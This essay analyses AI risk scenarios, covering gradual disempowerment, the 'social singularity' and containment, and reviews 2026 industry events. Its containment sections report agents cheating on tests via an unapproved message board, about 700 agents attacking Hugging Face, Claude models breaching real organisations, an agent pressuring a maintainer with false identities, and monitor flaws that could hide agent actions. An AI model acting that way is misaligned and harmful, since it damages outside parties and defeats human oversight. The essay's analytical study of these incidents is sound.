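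Companies would have several reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that waited for human managers to approve every decision could lose customers to a faster rival. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers, but few comparable requirements apply to AI. Once people expect a profession to disappear, fewer train for it, so employers need AI even more.

In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete. This can happen because machines initially make people more productive at the remaining tasks, but eventually too few of those tasks are left. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers' position was secure.

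People could also become richer while they lost influence. Suppose that people control 99% of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses control 1%. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 30%, after 30 years people will spend more than twice as much but control only about 8% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

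Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas and habits that spread from person to person. A useful recipe tends to survive because it helps the people who cook it, and a cult that kills its members tends to disappear with them. AI weakens this limit on harmful ideas because AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that harmed people could keep spreading even with few human followers left.

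A small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but the personality spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

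Human culture could also flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have limited influence in the countries around them.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and carry out orders. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar problem if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a change in a government's income does not decide the outcome by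 itself.

Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might fire whenever it was ordered to. AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much about how the country was run.

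### How each loss makes the others worse

Institutions often correct one another. Governments tax and regulate companies, and journalists expose government misconduct. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking.

Something similar could happen with AI. A company replaces staff with AI systems, earns more, and spends some of the money on lobbying against restrictions and on advertising that makes AI workers seem normal. With weaker rules and a friendlier public, other companies replace their staff too. The people who lost their jobs have less money to campaign against these changes, and they cannot threaten to strike.

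Some remedies could reduce people's influence in other ways. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone a comfortable income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain more control over what people could see. These policies might still be worthwhile, but the public would have to rely much more on its ability to vote a bad government out.

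International competition makes restraint harder. A country that kept people in important jobs might fall behind in wealth or military strength if other countries did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

### A slow loss with a fast ending

Paul Christiano described a gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes and succeed without making anyone safer. As more of society pursues such targets, people slowly lose the ability to steer it. In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence, and these can eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

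People might be unable to reverse the change by the time they wanted to. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a collective AI system much more powerful than humanity would leave people with no alternative to it and could also stop them from undoing what they had built. He said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be machines that did not want the changes undone.

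Many readers took the first part of the 2019 essay to describe a long decline with no violent takeover. In the comments, Christiano accepted that he had been misleading about this. He expected machines to take over after the slow phase, perhaps about a year later. He focused on the slow phase because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow phase could last. If people still had reasonably trustworthy AI, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and repair most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. His argument makes a long, stable decline less plausible, but a gradual loss of control could still determine how well placed people were to respond when the crisis came.

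### What the evidence shows so far

Employment is one of the first places to look for signs that AI is making people less necessary. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. According to Brookings, studies of this kind combine a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI with data on who works in it. The paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole.

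The 19% measures the fall in employment in the exposed jobs relative to the less exposed jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, this gap would mean that employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%. If the less exposed jobs had not grown, it would mean a fall of 19%.

Economists also disagree about the cause. Google economists attributed the original finding to interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and a company that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses experienced staff. The November 2025 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which put the relative decline at 16%, provides some evidence against this explanation. The decline remained after the paper accounted for shocks to individual firms, and also when it excluded technology companies. It was concentrated in occupations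 where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. They date the start of these effects to 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else may have contributed to the early decline.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would not show that people had lost influence over the economy, because most workers still have their jobs, wages and ability to strike. The gap matters more as a possible early stage of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Companies that stop hiring junior staff will eventually have fewer experienced people who can check an AI system's work, and that alone could make them rely more on AI.

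Surveys of AI adoption and experiments on persuasion are also common measures, but neither shows whether people can still get their way when they disagree with a machine. A survey may count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same way as one that lets AI choose its suppliers. An experiment can show that a model changes people's opinions in a test, but outside the test people also hear from friends, opponents and rival AI systems.

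*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several measures that come closer. Each could still mislead.

| Proposed measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Whether AI is replacing people as a source of income | People might still decide how to spend the money |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Whether managers still run their firms | A manager who approves every AI recommendation looks like a human decision-maker |
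| Share of popular content that AI creates | Whether people still produce most of their culture | People may have commissioned and edited the content |
| Complexity of new laws | Whether citizens can understand the rules | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

The measure of company decisions would be more useful if it also recorded how often managers overruled the AI and what happened when they did. Two hospitals could use the same software but depend on it to different degrees. Doctors at one might reject one AI recommendation in ten, while doctors at the other could not run a ward without the system.

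### Would owners and voters keep control?

One objection is that people with power have strong reasons to keep it. If a company's AI managers began spending its profits on something no shareholder wanted, the shareholders could vote to replace them. If people were going hungry while data centres multiplied, a politician could win an election by promising to feed them. On this view, a few people are more likely to end up with far too much power than humanity as a whole is to lose control.

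Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems may work too quickly and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind those who did not. They also cite an argument that ownership gives little protection when an economy changes fast. England's landed aristocracy was rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution, but much of its power passed to entrepreneurs.

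The example shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people. Power would pass to machines only if owners missed the signs that their AI systems no longer served them, or decided that they would lose too much by acting. Whether well-aligned AI would warn the owners in time is a question about value alignment.

The objection is also little comfort to anyone who isn't an owner. A person with no job and no shares would have little economic influence whether a few billionaires controlled the AI systems or nobody did. That person could still vote, but how much the vote counted would depend on a government that needed its citizens less and less.

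### The missing resistance

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that in Kasirzadeh's scenario and in that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken politics, which leads to more job losses. He thinks real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people who see a danger organise against it.

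He cites the English textile workers known as the Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He expects some people to side with AI, especially if their jobs depend on it or they have become attached to AI companions, and he thinks the two camps could come into open conflict.

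Jedlička also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and social security, which might soften the effects of job losses. China's government tightly controls the economy and could slow the use of AI if it chose. People in one country might therefore lose influence years before people in another, and those elsewhere could learn from it.

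The earlier accounts partly answer this criticism. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and people in her account do resist. For example, citizens object to surveillance, but the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people and institutions to hold out against AI, but think competitors that give in will displace them. They also believe people can still intervene. Jedlička is right that neither account examines organised movements in any depth, but both include a little resistance.

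Jedlička's historical cases support both sides. The Luddites show that people fight back, but they did not stop the spread of machinery, and Jedlička says that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. The striking screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike works when the employer loses something from it, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers would lose very little.

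Timing may therefore matter more than whether people resist. People have the most bargaining power early, while companies and governments still need them, but the harm is also hardest to see then, and wages may even be rising. If they wait until the loss is obvious, a strike may no longer hurt anyone, and the police may no longer need human officers. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. He also warns that a revolt could fail, and that suppressing it could strengthen the existing order for decades.

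## How the expectation of powerful AI could itself disrupt society

Jedlička argues that people will react even to AI that does not exist yet, and that their reaction could matter more than the technology. Workers who strike over automation, by contrast, are usually reacting to something that has already begun. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

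Jedlička requires the reaction to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a protest or a delayed law is not enough. Such a reaction can affect whether the expected threshold ever arrives. A prediction of runaway AI might frighten people into preventing it, or people might ignore the warnings and the technology would arrive anyway. He therefore treats the two singularities as partly independent events and complains that most scenarios treat them as one.

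### From a bank run to a political movement

Jedlička's simplest example is a bank run. Suppose a sound bank owes its customers $100 million and keeps $20 million in cash, with the rest in loans it cannot call in quickly. A rumour spreads that the bank is failing. If customers with more than a fifth of the deposits ask for their money on the same day, the bank cannot pay, and the rumour comes true. Even a customer who knows the rumour is false should withdraw her money if she thinks the others believe it.

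Belief in powerful AI can be self-fulfilling in a similar way. A laboratory that thinks its rival is about to automate AI research has a reason to hurry, and hurrying brings the automation closer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society pressures competitors to develop it first. They point out that Vinge had already listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would produce the singularity.

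Unlike fear of a bank failure, which can only make the failure more likely, fear of AI can either speed up the technology or hold it back. Several of Jedlička's other mechanisms affect which happens.

One way the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society is by mobilising people into opposing camps. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his prediction became part of that conflict when political movements adopted his analysis as a programme and their opponents organised against them. Jedlička expects two camps to form over AI, which he calls "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He sees early signs of the second in hunger strikes and in attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He adds that the real cause of a grievance may matter less than what people believe caused it. If a badly run company dismisses staff and the public blames AI, the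 anger will be directed at AI.

Lock-in can keep a decision in effect after the mood that led to it has changed. Jedlička thinks early choices about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) will shape later systems. A company that published a model's weights when it was optimistic could not recall every copy if the public later became alarmed.

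The same expectation can also affect countries differently. China's government, for example, tightly controls what the public hears about AI, while the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. A movement strong enough to stop development in one country might only shift it to another.

The last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. People become attached to things that respond to them. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered touch and warmth, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Jedlička accepts that nobody has conclusive evidence about whether such bonds replace human ones in the long run. Reactance works the other way, because people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom push back to recover it. One patient might therefore become loyal to an AI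 carer that another sees as a guard.

He acknowledges that he cannot say when a social singularity would happen and that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms. He also does not rule out an AI takeover that has nothing to do with public opinion.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, showed why the timing is so hard to predict. In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot without any company, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds would look almost the same in an opinion poll.

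Another weakness of Jedlička's theory is that he doesn't specify how powerful a reaction must be. His definition also covers reactions that speed AI up, not only those that slow it down. Almost any large change in the industry could count, so it helps to ask whether people acted on what they expected or on something that had already happened, and whether AI development then changed course.

### A date in 2034

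Six months before Jedlička's paper, Pedersen used the phrase "social singularity" in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post that is partly a joke. He set out to calculate the date of the singularity to the millisecond and concluded that people's reactions to machines were accelerating, while the machines themselves were improving steadily.

Pedersen used five series of figures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
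- tokens per dollar, meaning how much text a dollar buys from a model
- the gaps between major model releases
- the share of code that AI writes
- the number of papers in the past year on "emergence", the appearance of new and often surprising abilities in AI models

To each series he fitted the curve

x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c

Here t is the date, t_s is the date when the curve becomes infinite, k controls its steepness and c shifts it up or down. If k is 10 and c is zero, x rises from 1 at ten years before t_s to 2 at five years, 10 at one year and 120 at one month.

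Pedersen tried many values of t_s for each series and checked how well the curve fit. If a series rises in a straight line, a later date always fits better, because the curve is almost straight far from t_s. Four of the series behaved this way. Only the emergence papers had a best date, which fell on a Tuesday in 2034. He concluded that "machines are improving at a constant rate" while people are "freaking out" ever faster.

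The four machine series cannot support the first half of that sentence. An MMLU score cannot exceed 100%, so it can't follow a curve that goes to infinity. The ceiling, which Pedersen acknowledges, also hides progress. A model that halves its errors gains 30 points if it starts at 40%, but only 4 if it starts at 92%. When a reader found three wrong scores in the post, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on the date.

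The series on AI-written code has only two points. A straight line fits any two points exactly, and so does Pedersen's curve for any choice of t_s, so we can't tell from the series whether progress is speeding up.

Pedersen fitted his curve to the logarithm of tokens per dollar, because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. If a dollar buys 1,000 tokens one year, 10,000 the next and 100,000 the year after, the base-10 logarithms are 3, 4 and 5, which lie on a straight line even though the number of tokens grows tenfold each year.

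The release gaps may even support the opposite conclusion. Pedersen inverted this series so that shorter gaps scored higher. If he did that by subtraction, a straight line means the gap shrinks by the same amount each year. A gap that falls from 12 months to 9, 6 and then 3 raises the pace of releases from 1 a year to about 1.3, 2 and 4. If the trend continued, the gap would reach zero on a definite date and the pace would become infinite, which is the behaviour Pedersen was looking for.

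Pedersen's method also cannot distinguish ordinary exponential growth from a curve with a pole, a date at which the curve becomes infinite. If the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are yearly figures, his procedure still gives a best date for a pole, a little under two years after the last figure, with a nearly perfect fit. Taking logarithms first removes the date. He used logarithms for a machine series but not for the emergence papers, so the contrast he found between machines and people may come partly from his choice of scale.

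Fisher and Severini give older examples of curves that misled people. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake when he fitted a curve that levels off to internet adoption and expected adoption to stop at about 72%. In the United States, adoption is now around 92%.

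Even a perfect fit to the emergence papers would show only how often researchers write about one topic. Pedersen has better evidence from the job market that expectations of AI have an effect. American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025, and he cites a report that companies were cutting staff because of what AI might do, not what it had done. But employers explicitly blamed AI for only about 55,000 of those layoffs, or 5%, which is weak support for his claim that the labour market is "snapping".

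Pedersen and Jedlička also mean different things by a social singularity. For Pedersen, it happens when people can no longer make coherent decisions together about machines. Jedlička's version may require people to coordinate very well, at least if they are to stop a technology that powerful companies want to build.

### What moved people in 2026

Investors have acted on the expectation of powerful AI without waiting for an incident. Axios reports that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Such funding advances development, but investment in AI had been growing for years, so this looks like the continuation of a trend.

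Calls for restraint also began before the year's best-known incident. In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties, that could slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic said other leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed.

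In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Less than two weeks later, employees of the leading AI companies were signing a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, nearly half from Anthropic and almost a quarter anonymous, according to a copy of the list preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later passed 1,200.

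The letter, which Clark reproduces, begins with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The recent attack may have encouraged some people to sign, but the reason they gave was what they expected to happen. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

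Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which any laboratory that slowed down alone risked falling behind. A laboratory that wants to slow down keeps going if it expects its rivals to, just as a depositor in a bank run who wants the bank to survive still withdraws her money if she expects others to. Better information about what the others are doing would help in both cases, and this was part of what the signatories wanted.

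Government officials had meanwhile intervened for a different reason. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. In OpenAI's case, officials acted on abilities the model already had, without relying on a theory of the singularity. The interventions affected who could use the models and when, but not whether the companies would build stronger ones.

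In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He admitted that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. The attack moved him mainly because of what he thought it foreshadowed. The effects of the expectation and the attack are hard to separate, since an actual attack can make a prediction much easier to believe.

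Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study how to prevent such behaviour. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI became a good reason to slow down only once models were capable of behaviour that researchers could study.

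His rivals quickly gave him limited support. Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das (2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI model development amid rising risks*) that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves.

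The political response resembled what Jedlička calls countermobilisation. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump and Amodei both expected AI to be enormously important but drew opposite conclusions about how fast to build it.

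Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord recommended steps similar to his own plan for evaluators. The accord is named after a technology that people expect, but auditors and internal controls would also make sense as a response to the summer's break-in. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures sets a speed for development.

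The best example of the expectation of powerful AI changing development itself came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and it would wait longer if the improvements were not ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year had followed incidents.

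The effect on AI's progress was probably tiny. The AI Futures Project models how fast AI might advance, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median estimate that a six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model to improve later models for 14 days after training. Lifland expects that keeping this promise throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

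These figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain, and the group wants a full pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company released new models on 9 November. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches takes that disclosure as a sign that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when to resume.

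Some investors reacted at once when Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Those who sold seem to have been betting that other companies would also replace outside software with their own.

By Jedlička's standard, these events do not yet amount to a social singularity. The expectation of powerful AI has led to investment, promises and a short delay, but it has not clearly changed the direction of AI development.

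### A sudden event without a takeoff

If a social singularity happened, neither side of the argument over AI safety would have described it well. It would be as abrupt as a takeoff, but it wouldn't require a machine to escape or even improve very much. A political break could come while AI itself was improving slowly, just as a bank that has been sound for decades can fail in an afternoon. Critics who expect gradual change often assume instead that slow technical progress gives society time to adjust.

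Tools for controlling AI would not calm a panic directly, but they might help by changing what people believe. Governments insure bank deposits partly because customers who know their money is safe have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so the insurance can work without ever paying out. Jedlička says that the future depends on whether alignment succeeds "in reality or in perception". Reassurance that later proved false could make a panic worse. Outside inspection of AI companies could help with both reality and perception, as long as the inspectors have enough access to be believed. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised.

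People who work on AI safety also contribute to the expectation of a takeoff, since they have to describe the danger to prepare for it. A convincing warning might persuade a government to restrain AI companies, but it might also persuade a government that it must not let another country build powerful AI first.

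## What containment does when there is no takeoff

Of the three preparations that critics complain about, containment is the most closely tied to the idea of a sudden takeoff. In the narrow sense, containment means isolating a system, either by running it on computers with no outside connection or by letting it communicate only through a channel its developers control.

Early writers on superintelligence wanted to isolate it because they thought nobody could recall a machine that had escaped and copied itself onto other computers. Many, like Vinge, doubted that any barrier would hold. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the person guarding him to let him out.

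Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the word more broadly in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, to mean society's ability to control a technology, limit its spread and, if necessary, shut it down. This includes laws, treaties and professional norms as well as technical barriers. He counts nuclear weapons as a rare partial success, since only a few states have them. If a laboratory kept its own model perfectly isolated while competitors sold similar ones to anyone, it would have contained its model in the narrow sense, but society would not have contained the technology in Suleyman's sense.

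### Four parts, none of which needs a superintelligence

Containing a system takes a boundary, a set of permitted actions, a way to observe the system, and a way to stop it. Large American banks now apply all four to the AI agents they use in payments and wealth management, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They separate agents from critical systems and limit which accounts and tools each agent can use. They record what an agent did and whether a person approved it, and have backup plans in case they need to shut one down. A bank can have reason to use these controls even if it doesn't expect its agents to outgrow human control.

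Luuk gives a theoretical reason that containment matters at every level of ability. He defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. An agent with a lot of control can do great harm without much intelligence, which he compares to rulers of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state. For example, a badly written program with permission to delete a company's records can delete them all.

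Luuk's simulation of artificial researchers included a version in which ten steps required authorisation. In purely digital work, these delays cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting for approval adds the same time to both researchers' work. For example, if one researcher finishes a project in 10 days and another in 90, adding a 30-day wait to each makes the totals 40 and 120 days, which reduces a ninefold advantage to threefold.

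The result depends on the assumption that nobody can get around the approvals. Luuk accepts that these measures cannot catch an agent that bypasses them and acts before anyone responds, and he thinks purely digital systems are the most exposed. He therefore wants critical actions to require either something physical, such as a key, or the agreement of several people.

### What happened when agents left their tests

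The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of cheating on a test. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

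OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another noticed evidence that it was on the real internet but then decided that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

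The third case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

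| Incident | Boundary | Scale | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke out | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 in the attack | Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | Anthropic reviewed old records in July and found incidents dating back to April |
| AISI | Deliberately open to the internet | 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic about three days after the first action |

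The rates in the table, one run in about 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI, measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs that led to a breach of a real organisation, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test. AISI had also given the agents internet access on purpose, and errors in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible by permitted means.

The boundary failed or was missing in all three cases, so the outcome depended on the other parts of containment. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but it was using general security monitoring, which detected the activity only after the fact. Claude models broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the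 configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since said that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This strengthens the case for containment, because a barrier can stop a harmful action even when nobody has predicted it or understood its cause.

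METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, The Decoder reports. Manifold, a security company, counted 59 public incidents of harmful and unintended actions between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. These counts include only what companies have chosen or been forced to reveal, and OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

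### The pauses that followed

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually let the work resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

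Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan (2026). It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in April, before anybody knew about these incidents.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security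 concerns*.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its barriers. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

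Containment also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. A company in close competition has a reason to reduce that percentage, and Luuk expects the same pressure to weaken any approval step that slows an agent.

### Does this answer the critics?

The incidents unfolded within hours or days, and one involved hundreds of agents acting together. None required an intelligence explosion, since the agents were not redesigning themselves and their developers could still switch them off. The critics' argument fails for events of this kind. People first wanted containment because of an imagined superintelligence, but in these incidents ordinary companies and a government laboratory needed it.

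However, these cases are a favourable test for containment. An agent leaving its test environment is the ordinary failure most like the escape that early writers feared, so it is no surprise that the same precautions apply. The July cases also came from tests of hacking ability, and both AISI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

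The incidents also suggest that containment may work better against today's agents than against the superintelligence it was meant for. Even far less capable models escaped an environment their developer had tried to seal. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent more incidents. AISI admits that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have got its code accepted.

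People who expect a takeoff see the same events as support for their view. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. But the case for better containment of today's agents doesn't depend on whether a takeoff comes. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, banks and laboratories would still have to control the agents they already have.

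### When people invite the system in

Containment is much weaker against gradual harm, because a system can cause it without crossing a boundary. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, who open it themselves, paste in things like a contract or a medical result, and ask what to do. When it answers, it is doing what both OpenAI and the user intended.

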